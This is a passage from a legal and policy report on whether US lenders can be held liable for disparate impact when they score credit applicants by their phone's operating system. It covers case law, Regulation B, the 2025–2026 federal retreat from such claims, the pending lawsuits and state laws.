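| Credit scores equally precise for both groups | 54.5% | 45.4% | 0.83 | 6.0% |

Making the scores equally precise would cut the approval gap from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points and lift the ratio above four-fifths. Nearly half of the extra approvals come from fewer mistaken refusals. The benefit is much smaller for low-income applicants, whose approval rate rises by only 0.8 points. The middle row shows that the ratio can mislead, since removing the lender's other information improves it slightly even though many more creditworthy minority applicants are refused.

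These results come from a model that was estimated on refinancing loans and assumes perfect competition and bell-shaped risks. They estimate what equally precise scores would achieve, but nobody has shown that device data can provide that precision. Better information can also reduce a group's approvals, as Coots and colleagues estimated for Black applicants on the fintech platform. VantageScore understates Black borrowers' risk, which also suggests that more accurate scores could reduce their approvals. But Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson found no such bias among mortgage applicants, so the effect may depend on the type of loan.

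The German furniture shop is still the closest real-world test for unscorable applicants, and using the digital footprint there didn't raise their approval rate. Whether an American lender would approve more of them depends on how many it was approving before. A lender that was refusing them all could increase approvals the most.

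## The three-step legal test applied to a device variable

The test for disparate impact has three steps. First, the plaintiff (the applicant or agency that sues) must show that one of the lender's practices caused a gap between groups. The lender can then offer a business justification. Even if it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court developed this test in cases about jobs and housing. None of the cases below involved a phone or a credit score, so they apply only by analogy to a lender that uses an applicant's operating system in its scoring.

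### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court called business necessity "the touchstone" and condemned "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment (reprinted in part in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

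*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) added the last step. Even if a test is related to the job, workers can win by showing that another method would also serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact cases harder for plaintiffs to win. At salmon canneries in Alaska, most unskilled workers were non-White and most skilled workers were White. The Court held that this contrast proved little, because the proper comparison was between the people in the skilled jobs and the people qualified for them. The workers also had to identify the particular practice responsible for the disparity. The employer only had to produce evidence that the practice significantly served its legitimate goals, and the workers then had to disprove that claim.

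Congress reversed much of *Wards Cove* for Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which makes employers prove that a practice is job-related and necessary. But it didn't make that change to other statutes, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Court still applied *Wards Cove* to age discrimination in employment. Whether *Wards Cove* or the 1991 standard applies to lending is therefore open to argument.

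The Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) extended the test to housing. A Dallas non-profit challenged how Texas distributed federal tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were White, but only 37.4% in areas at least 90% White. The Court ruled five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims (SCOTUSblog, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project*). It also stressed that such liability "has always been properly limited", a passage the law firm WilmerHale highlights for defendants in *Disparate Impact Survives Court Outlines Limitations on Liability*.

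One limit is "robust causality", which requires a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap to identify a policy of the defendant's that caused it. Courts should dismiss cases early if the plaintiff can't. The Court's first reason was that it would be unfair to hold defendants liable for racial disparities they didn't create. It also worried that businesses and governments would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves from lawsuits, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

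### The effects test in Regulation B

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test" concept, "as outlined in the employment field" in Griggs and Albemarle, to apply to credit. The official commentary, as NCLC quotes it, said that a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means.

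That sentence contains all three steps but doesn't make clear who has to prove what. The commentary noted that Congress had set out the burdens of proof for employment cases in the 1991 Act, which suggests that a lender had to prove its business need, but the commentary didn't say outright that the same burdens applied to credit.

The CFPB deleted this language when it rejected disparate-impact claims under ECOA. A court that disagreed with the CFPB would still need to choose a version of the test, and might consult the old commentary.

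### Challenging the phone or the whole model

In one of the invented examples above, phone owners also tend to earn more. The lender approves 75.2% of group A and 68.9% of group B, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. Without the 20-point bonus for owning the phone, the gap would be 5.1 percentage points.

A plaintiff who challenges the whole model can cite the full 6.3-point disparity, but the lender can then defend the whole model, and most credit models predict default reasonably well. If the plaintiff challenges only the phone variable, the lender must justify that variable on its own and can't rely on the predictive power of income or late payments. But the plaintiff can then attribute only 1.2 points of the disparity to the phone variable, which a court might dismiss as trivial.

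Wards Cove and Inclusive Communities both favour the narrower challenge, to the device variable rather than the whole model. When Inclusive Communities returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost in 2016 because it had objected to the state's use of discretion in general and hadn't isolated a specific practice. The 1991 Act lets workers challenge an entire decision-making process if its parts can't be separated for analysis, but a lender could argue that this exception doesn't apply because it can usually refit its model without the device variable.

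Testing one variable at a time can hide the cause of a gap. Suppose a model uses both a phone's operating system and its manufacturer. If the lender deletes the operating system and refits the model, the gap stays the same, because only Apple makes iPhones and the model can still identify them by manufacturer. Deleting only the manufacturer doesn't change the gap either. Each variable looks harmless, although deleting both would shrink the gap. In a case like this, it makes more sense to treat all the device data as one practice.

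A lender that accepts applications only through an app is in a weaker position. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written exam for promotion to supervisor. The employer then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that Black candidates had a higher promotion rate overall than White candidates. The Court held that this didn't excuse the exam, because candidates who failed it couldn't be promoted at all. Requiring a smartphone also excludes everyone without one, so approving more of the older applicants who have one might not be a defence. A model that only adds or subtracts points for the operating system is less like the exam, because other inputs can make up for lost points.

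### Whom to compare

Wards Cove requires a comparison among qualified people, but in lending it isn't obvious who is qualified. If the lender's own score defines who is qualified, any gap disappears, because applicants with equal scores get equal treatment. But this assumes the score is right, which is the point in dispute. Actual repayment is a better measure. In the earlier example, where an input was less reliable for group B, the lender approved both groups at the same rate but refused 40% of B's safe borrowers and only 10% of A's.

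Applicant records also leave out people who never applied. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), women challenged Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards, which would have excluded about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. The Court accepted these national figures because women who knew they were too small might not have applied. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could use Pew's ownership figures against an app-only lender.

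ECOA may block that argument, however, because it protects "applicants". Regulation B's protections generally cover only people who have asked for or received credit, according to the CFPB. The Fair Housing Act's lending provision protects "any person", so someone who couldn't apply for a mortgage because they had no smartphone has a better chance under that statute.

### Did the lender cause the gap?

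The effect of an input in a model is easier to trace than the effect of an official's discretion. The lender can score the same applications with and without the operating system variable and count the decisions that change. The dispute over the ownership gap is harder, since the lender has no influence over who buys an Android phone.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about gaps of this kind. The same Dallas non-profit sued the owners and managers of apartment complexes that refused tenants with federal housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. The Fifth Circuit read the Supreme Court's Inclusive Communities decision as stricter than the federal housing regulation and found that the complaint didn't allege robust causation, according to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019). It reasoned in part that the landlords hadn't caused Black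 people to be the largest group of voucher holders in the area. A lender could similarly argue that it hadn't caused any link between being Black and owning an Android phone.

The Fourth Circuit had taken a different view the year before, in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park*. The Virginia park required every adult resident to prove that they were in the country legally. Latino residents of the state were about ten times as likely as others to be unable to prove this. The court accepted the disparity as evidence of causation at the first step. The park hadn't caused anyone's immigration status, but the court considered it enough that the park's policy turned an existing difference into a greater risk of eviction.

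The Fourth Circuit's approach fits Griggs better. Duke Power didn't run the segregated schools that had given Black workers an inferior education, but it still lost. If defendants had to answer only for differences they created themselves, hardly any neutral requirement could fail the test. Even so, a lender in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, the states the Fifth Circuit covers, would have a good chance of ending a case about operating systems at this step.

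### Is predicting default enough?

A lender's natural defence is that Android users default more often. The old commentary on Regulation B gave this defence some support. In its example, a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit might exclude more women and minority applicants, but the lender could probably keep the minimum if it could demonstrate a relationship between income and creditworthiness. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst similarly expected Title VII, which covers employment, to allow most models that accurately predict a legitimate quality, even if the patterns in the data reflect past prejudice.

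In its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, looked for both a statistical relationship to loan performance and an understandable relationship to the individual applicant's creditworthiness. Income easily meets both conditions. For a phone's operating system, the lender would have to explain the connection to the borrower's creditworthiness, for instance that an expensive phone is a sign of savings.

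The first phone example in this report shows why the extra condition matters. In that example, phone ownership passes a purely statistical test only because the groups differ in both their default rates and their ownership rates, and a lender can't use group membership to justify its model.

Asking for an explanation isn't a very reliable safeguard, because people can think of a plausible story for almost any correlation. Berg and colleagues suggested two reasons why owning an iPhone might predict default, wealth and character, but their data couldn't separate them. Checking whether the phone predicts default within each racial group would be more informative.

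In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed letting lenders defend a model by showing that it predicted credit risk and that its inputs weren't substitutes or close proxies for protected traits. HUD dropped this defence from its final rule in 2020. The defence would have left lenders and courts arguing over how close a proxy has to be, and a device variable only loosely correlated with race would probably have passed.

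Whichever standard applies, the quality of the evidence matters. In Albemarle, the employer hired an expert shortly before trial to check its tests against supervisors' ratings of current workers. The Court rejected the study partly because those workers were mostly White and experienced, unlike many of the people who would take the tests. Lenders have a similar problem because they have repayment records only for applicants they approved. HUD's 2013 regulation also ruled out justifications that were "hypothetical or speculative", so an American lender would need more than the results from the German furniture shop.

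The size of the accuracy gain also matters. Device type and operating system added 1.7 percentage points to the AUC of the German digital footprint, while the iPhone variable added only 0.3 points at the Indian lender. Even under Wards Cove, the version of the test most favorable to defendants, an insubstantial justification isn't enough. A lender with a gain of 0.3 points might have trouble at this step, unless the small average gain came from a few applicants for whom the phone was very informative.

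### How good an alternative must be

The trial court in Inclusive Communities had made Texas prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to Midpage, a legal research site. The Fifth Circuit rejected this and put the burden on the plaintiff, as did the Supreme Court. Most versions of the test also put this burden on the plaintiff. They differ more on who must justify the practice and how closely an alternative must match it.

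| Version of the test | Who must justify the practice | Who must show an alternative | How good the alternative must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards Cove (1989) | Employer offers evidence, workers must disprove it | Workers | Equally effective, taking account of cost |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Employer must prove it | Workers | Not defined, but the Act restores the law before Wards Cove |
| Regulation B commentary (until 2026) | Probably the lender | Not stated | Meets the need "as well", within reason |
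| HUD regulation (2013) | Defendant must prove it | Plaintiff | Serves the defendant's interest |
| Inclusive Communities (2015) | Defendant has leeway to explain its interest | Plaintiff | Available, and serves the defendant's legitimate needs |

In 2013, HUD refused to add the words "equally effective" to its standard for an alternative. Its 2020 rule required an alternative to be equally effective without materially greater costs, but a federal court blocked the rule before it took effect.

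The simplest alternative is to leave the operating system out of the score. At the German shop, dropping the device variables would have lowered the footprint's AUC to about 67.9%. If an alternative must be equally effective, the lender can win by pointing to that drop. If it only has to serve the lender's legitimate needs, the plaintiff can argue that 67.9% is good enough, particularly if the lender also has a credit bureau score.

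Requiring an alternative model to be exactly as accurate would make the last step almost useless, because a lender normally keeps a variable that improved the model a little, and dropping it will nearly always make the model a little worse. Allowing any loss of accuracy, however large, would also be unreasonable, since the lender has to pay for the extra defaults. The old commentary's phrase "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" seems a sensible compromise, because it leaves room to ignore differences too small to affect the business. A difference of 0.3 points could easily disappear when the lender tests the model on new borrowers.

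To show that another model would work, the plaintiff also needs the lender's data or at least its test results, which plaintiffs usually can't get before a lawsuit. The lender can deny the disparity, defend the variable and compare alternatives using records that the plaintiff has never seen.

### Age and missing smartphones

The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires a scoring system that uses age to give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as it gives the most favoured younger group.

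This rule doesn't directly stop a lender from scoring smartphone ownership, because the lender would be giving points for the phone and not for age. But adults aged 65 and over are 18 percentage points less likely to own a smartphone than adults under 50, so a 20-point bonus for owning one would put them 3.6 points further behind on average.

Regulation B separately bars lenders who rely on human judgement instead of a scoring system from basing a decision on age or on "information related exclusively to age". Smartphone ownership isn't related exclusively to age, since some younger people don't own a smartphone and most older people do.

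An older applicant would therefore usually have to argue disparate impact. The lender could avoid the problem by giving everyone aged 62 or over the 20 points, whether or not they own a smartphone. Regulation B lets any credit system favour applicants of that age. The lender could keep the phone in its model, although the model would lose some accuracy if older people without smartphones default more often. Giving the same points to every Black applicant would be disparate treatment, so lenders have more legal ways to fix an age gap than a racial one.

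This also helps an older plaintiff at the last step, because they can name an alternative that the regulation expressly permits. It is less clear how strong the lender's justification would have to be. An employer can defend a practice that harms older workers by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a lighter burden than business necessity. ECOA has no such provision, but a court might still apply a similar standard.

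Some lenders use different scoring formulas for different ages. If one formula covers people in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the CFPB doesn't treat the system as scoring the age of elderly applicants. If the lender puts elderly applicants in a narrower age band of their own, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure their age doesn't count against them. A large penalty for having no smartphone that appears only in the formula for older people might therefore break the age rule even without proof of disparate impact.

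### When a proxy becomes disparate treatment

The CFPB still prohibits intentional proxies, and a lender can't justify using one by showing that it predicts default. But it is hard to decide what counts as intention when the lender simply wants to predict default.

Two Supreme Court cases help to distinguish using a factor that correlates with a protected trait from using it because of that correlation. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs at a time when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld the policy under the Constitution. The legislature knew that women would lose out, but it had adopted the policy in spite of that effect, not because of it. *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) concerned a company accused of firing a 62-year-old employee shortly before he earned a pension. The Court held that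 years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. But it added that an employer who targets people close to a pension because they are likely to be old may be discriminating by age.

A lender discriminates intentionally if it picks the operating system as a variable because a chart shows how well it separates Black from White applicants. Picking it because Android users have defaulted more often is not intentional discrimination, even if the lender later learns that more Black applicants use Android. Emails, design documents and the inputs a lender considered and rejected could show how it chose the variable.

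Suppose no person chose to include the operating system in the model, and the software selected it only because it improved predictions. Under the CFPB's rule, this does not appear to be disparate treatment, because software that minimises prediction errors has no intention to disadvantage anyone.

The answer is less obvious once the lender learns that the operating system is useful only because it carries information about race. Suppose the lender learns this by adding estimates of race to a test version of the model and seeing the weight on the operating system fall to zero. It keeps the variable anyway because the model makes more money that way.

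Under *Feeney*, the lender could argue that it kept the variable in spite of its racial effect. But an employer or lender can commit disparate treatment without being hostile to a group. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the city made female employees pay about 15% more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The prediction was accurate and the purpose was financial, but the Court still found sex discrimination. A lender that knowingly uses an input only for the racial information in it is doing something quite similar, except that it uses a proxy for race instead of race itself.

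That argument seems persuasive when the weight falls to zero, but it is much weaker when the weight barely changes, as when Berg and colleagues added age and gender to their model. It also depends on the lender having run the test. A lender that never checks has a better defence against a disparate-treatment claim than one that checks and does nothing, which gives lenders a reason not to check. Disparate-impact law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the lender knew.

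Many commenters on the proposed rule told the CFPB that intent would be especially hard to prove for AI models. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain illegal and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers, but it didn't explain how to treat a proxy that software finds by itself. Industry commenters also wanted it to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left that question to the courts. Plaintiffs can therefore still offer an approval gap as evidence of intent, though they will probably need other evidence too.

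Regulation B has one rule about telephones, which dates from the age of landlines. A lender may consider whether there is a telephone in an applicant's home, but not whether it is listed in the applicant's name. The ban probably exists because married couples usually listed their phone under the husband's name, which made the listing partly a proxy for sex. It applies regardless of the lender's motive or how well a listing predicts repayment. The ban doesn't cover the type of phone, but it shows that a regulator can prohibit a particular input without leaving each case to the three-step test.

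## Where disparate-impact law applies to lenders now

A US lender can still lose a disparate-impact case over a device variable, but the case is now much more likely to come from a mortgage applicant or a state than from a federal agency. Between 2025 and 2026, federal agencies gave up such claims one after another. The agencies could change their own regulations, manuals and priorities, but not the statutes, and courts and states don't have to accept the agencies' interpretation of those statutes.

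### How the federal agencies withdrew

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) explains that all agencies had to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and that the administration would review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements based on disparate impact. The order binds agencies, but not judges or private plaintiffs.

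Bank regulators acted first. The OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the FDIC soon did the same. Examiners can look at a bank's models and loan records without suing, so the change removed the easiest way for anyone outside a bank to discover what effect a device variable had.

The CFPB published its proposal to change Regulation B on 13 November 2025 and allowed 30 days for comments. It received about 64,500, most of which opposed the proposal. The CFPB adopted the rule without changes and published it on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

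On 12 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, reached the same conclusion about ECOA in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The office wrote the opinion for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks.

In August the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). It had brought these claims under ECOA and under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair business practices that the agency began to use against discrimination in 2022. Section 5 has no list of protected traits and isn't limited to credit, so critics inside the agency doubted that Congress had meant it as a discrimination law.

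Several of the FTC's cases accused car dealers of charging Black and Latino customers more. The FTC has now agreed to modify some of the obligations it imposed on two dealers, Napleton and Passport, and on a person formerly associated with a third, Coulter. It will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticises the usual evidence, calling BISG an example of "dodgy" statistics and the four-fifths rule suspect. Defendants will probably quote this criticism when a state or private plaintiff relies on either method.

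### The argument over ECOA's wording

The CFPB bases its reading on Inclusive Communities, where the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just to people's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII, the employment law, prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, so the CFPB concludes that it covers only disparate treatment.

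The Fair Housing Act's own lending provision is a problem for this argument. It forbids discrimination "because of" race and other traits, in wording much like ECOA's, and doesn't mention effects either, but the Supreme Court held in the same case that it allows disparate-impact claims.

The CFPB replies that ECOA's exemptions differ from those in the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits. Appraisers would hardly need that exemption if the Act banned only intentional discrimination, so it implies that Congress expected disparate-impact claims. ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for scoring systems that use age, allow lenders to consider protected traits openly, so they would be useful even if ECOA banned only disparate treatment.

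The statutes do differ here, but Congress added the appraiser exemption in 1988, twenty years after the lending provision. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that the exemption came much later. If later events can show what the lending provision means, it is harder to dismiss what Congress said about ECOA in 1976.

That year, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and that Griggs and Albemarle should guide them. Supporters of the CFPB's rule object that the committee was writing two years after Congress had chosen the words "discriminate" and "on the basis of", but Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976 and added race then. The stronger objection is that Congress does not vote on committee reports.

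Opponents of the rule also point to ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, such as the difference between acting deliberately and recklessly. A simpler answer is that a lender can violate ECOA unintentionally without discriminating, for example by forgetting to send a rejected applicant a required notice.

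Few appeals courts have considered whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, accepted such claims in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), about a widow who lost her credit card when her husband died. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision for other reasons. Two more appeals courts assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. The CFPB points out that none of these courts analysed the statute's text closely, but it cites no appeals court that has rejected such claims.

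ECOA's history strongly favours the opponents, but its text somewhat favours the CFPB. Because the present Supreme Court gives much more weight to text, the CFPB's reading would probably win there. Lower courts could easily disagree with one another before a case reaches it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also warned that it was unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's interpretations.

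Courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading of ECOA, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute means, even if an agency's reading is reasonable. One industry group therefore suggested that the CFPB delete the effects test without saying whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but the CFPB stated that ECOA doesn't allow them.

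### What the CFPB's rule still prohibits

The ban on intentional proxies covers proxies chosen to help a group as well as those chosen to harm it. Suppose a lender starts using device data for unscorable applicants because it expects this to raise the approval rate of Black applicants. A rejected White applicant could argue that the lender was using the data as a proxy for race. The lender would be much safer if it had chosen the data because they predicted repayment, even if it made the same loans.

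Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders can still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it didn't prohibit such checks.

The rule also narrows an older ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The official commentary used to apply this ban to lenders' "acts or practices", and Rouzer credits it with stopping lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. The ban now covers only spoken or written words and images. Someone without a smartphone could once have argued that an app-only lender's app requirement was itself a discouraging practice, but would now have to point to something discouraging in the lender's words or images.

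### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation, filed the first suit in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, before the rule took effect. Rise Economy, another advocacy group, joined the suit, as did BLDS and SolasAI, which *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) describes as fair lending compliance companies. These two companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders have less reason to pay for disparate-impact testing if nobody can sue over disparate impact.

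The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to ECOA and beyond the CFPB's powers, and that the agency didn't follow the required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, was appointed.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October in federal district court in Massachusetts. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. The suit challenges the changes on disparate impact and discouragement, and new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle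 as ongoing when this suit was filed.

A win for the plaintiffs might not settle whether ECOA supports the effects test. If a judge struck down the rule because of Vought's appointment or a procedural mistake, the test would return to Regulation B. But a lender could still argue that the statute doesn't support it, and the next court would have to decide that question.

### Private suits under ECOA

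Rejected applicants can sue under ECOA without help from any agency. A plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit can rely on the 1982 decision, while a plaintiff in most other circuits would first have to persuade the court that ECOA covers disparate impact.

Even a plaintiff who persuades the court may be blocked by ECOA's good-faith defence, which protects lenders from liability for acts done in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later declares the rule invalid. A lender that has used applicants' phones in its credit scoring since July 2026 could argue that it relied on the new Regulation B. The plaintiff could reply that the rule doesn't require lenders to score phones, so doing so isn't an act in conformity with it. I don't think the outcome is obvious, but the defence gives lenders less reason to worry about loans made while the rule is in force.

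Lenders face more legal risk from older credit decisions. Plaintiffs generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so an applicant refused credit in June 2026, when Regulation B still included the effects test, could sue until June 2031.

The limited payout also discourages people from suing. ECOA allows plaintiffs to recover their actual losses, but it caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. An applicant who paid slightly too much interest on a small personal loan because of their phone has little to gain from suing, and a lawyer would need to find many others in the same position.

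Most car dealers are an exception to the new rule because the Federal Reserve Board, not the CFPB, writes their ECOA regulations. The CFPB copied its Regulation B, including the effects test, from the Board's in 2011, but the CFPB's 2026 rule can't change the Board's version. Unless the Board makes the same change, a customer who sues a dealer can still cite the effects test. The FTC won't bring such a case, however, and the bank or finance company that scores the customer's application usually comes under the CFPB's version.

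### Home loans

Disparate-impact claims are on much firmer ground for home loans. HUD can stop bringing them, but it can't overrule Inclusive Communities.

HUD (2026) proposed on 14 January to rescind the disparate-impact rules it first adopted in 2013. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), HUD's reason was that courts rather than agency regulations should determine when a housing practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect.

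Without the regulation, plaintiffs would have to rely on *Inclusive Communities* and each appeals court's earlier decisions. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that the burden of proof at the last step depends on the court. The Fifth Circuit's strict view of causation would also matter more, since plaintiffs there could no longer cite a national regulation with a different standard.

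Private plaintiffs have two years to sue under the Fair Housing Act, which doesn't cap punitive damages. They also have better evidence than plaintiffs in other lending cases, because most large mortgage lenders have to publish data on their applicants, including race and whether the lender approved the loan. A plaintiff can therefore find an approval gap before going to court. But the data don't show what phone each applicant used, so the plaintiff would still need the lender's records to connect the gap to a device variable.

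The Fair Housing Act's most serious limitation for device variables is that it doesn't cover age. If a lender requires a smartphone to apply for a mortgage, a 70-year-old without one might have a disability claim under the Act if, for instance, poor eyesight stops them from using one. Otherwise they would need to rely on ECOA, which covers age but may not cover disparate impact, or on a state law that covers both.

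### State law

States can give credit applicants more protection than ECOA does. ECOA overrides a state law on credit discrimination only if the two are inconsistent, and the CFPB cannot find them inconsistent if the state law gives applicants more protection. By its own terms, the FTC's policy statement doesn't override state law either.

The administration may still try to block state disparate-impact laws. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

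Fourteen state attorneys general responded to the federal withdrawal on 17 September 2026 with joint guidance on civil rights law, including in lending. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that they promised to keep enforcing both federal and state protections. States can sue local lenders, and the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that they can also sue national banks to enforce their own fair lending laws. That case began with New York's questions about racial gaps in mortgage lending. A state can't inspect a national bank's records as a federal examiner would, so it may have to sue before it can see how the bank's model works.

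#### New Jersey

New Jersey has gone furthest. Its civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule, effective December 2025, under a state law that covers credit, housing and employment. The law applies to all loans, including the personal loans and credit cards that the Fair Housing Act leaves out. The agency said in January 2025 guidance that the law covers disparate impact from automated decisions, even if the company using the software didn't design it.

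The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), which represents mortgage lenders, sued in federal court in September 2026 to block New Jersey's rule. Its lawyers called the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

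The CFPB worried that disparate-impact liability under ECOA could lead to racial quotas, a concern the Supreme Court had raised in Inclusive Communities. Opponents replied that credit isn't like a university with a fixed number of places, because approving one borrower needn't mean refusing another. That is true up to a point, but a lender with limited money has to choose between borrowers.

The MBA's objection is weaker against removing a device variable than against racial quotas. A lender that removes the operating system from its model removes it for every applicant. In Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court told courts to focus on ending the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral remedies. The objection would be stronger if New Jersey expected lenders to keep adjusting their models until approval rates were equal, however well they could justify a gap.

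#### Massachusetts, California and Colorado

Massachusetts has its own discrimination statute, and the state's highest court has accepted disparate-impact claims under it in employment and housing. The statute also bans several kinds of credit discrimination, including by age. The state attorney general applied disparate-impact law outside mortgages in a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

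In California, whether disparate-impact law applies depends on the type of loan. The state's housing law covers discriminatory effects in home lending. Plaintiffs suing other businesses usually rely on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, but California courts have read it to require intentional discrimination, except in disability cases. Someone challenging the effects of a device variable on credit card approvals therefore needs a different statute.

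In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in automated decisions, including lending decisions. The law defined the term to include unlawful differences in impact. A federal executive order in December 2025 singled out the algorithmic discrimination provision for criticism and created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law's effective date, so the original text isn't a reliable guide to what lenders must do.

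A state's law can also affect borrowers in other states. A lender that operates nationally could remove device data only for applicants in New Jersey, but it would have to build, test and maintain two models. If device data adds little accuracy, dropping it everywhere may be cheaper. The CFPB expected its rule to have a limited effect because lenders would still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act and state laws.

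### Who can still challenge a device variable

The table covers only disparate impact, not intentional proxies.

| Type of loan | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs under federal law | State enforcers under state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, or any loan for home improvements | Possible under the Fair Housing Act, but a low priority since April 2025 | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act, except for age and marital status | Yes in states whose housing laws cover effects, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey |
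| Credit card, personal loan or student loan | The CFPB and FTC reject such claims, and the OCC and FDIC no longer look for them | Under ECOA, if the court rejects the CFPB's reading | Yes in New Jersey unless a court blocks its rule, and probably in Massachusetts for some traits |
| Car loan | As above | As above, with the Federal Reserve's regulation as extra support against most dealers | As above |
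| Small-business loan | As above | Under ECOA, if the court rejects the CFPB's reading | Depends on whether the state's credit law covers businesses |

### The European Union and Britain

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". An apparently neutral practice is illegal if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate. So a lender would usually have to show that scoring applicants by their phones was necessary, whereas most versions of the American test require the plaintiff to find a better alternative.

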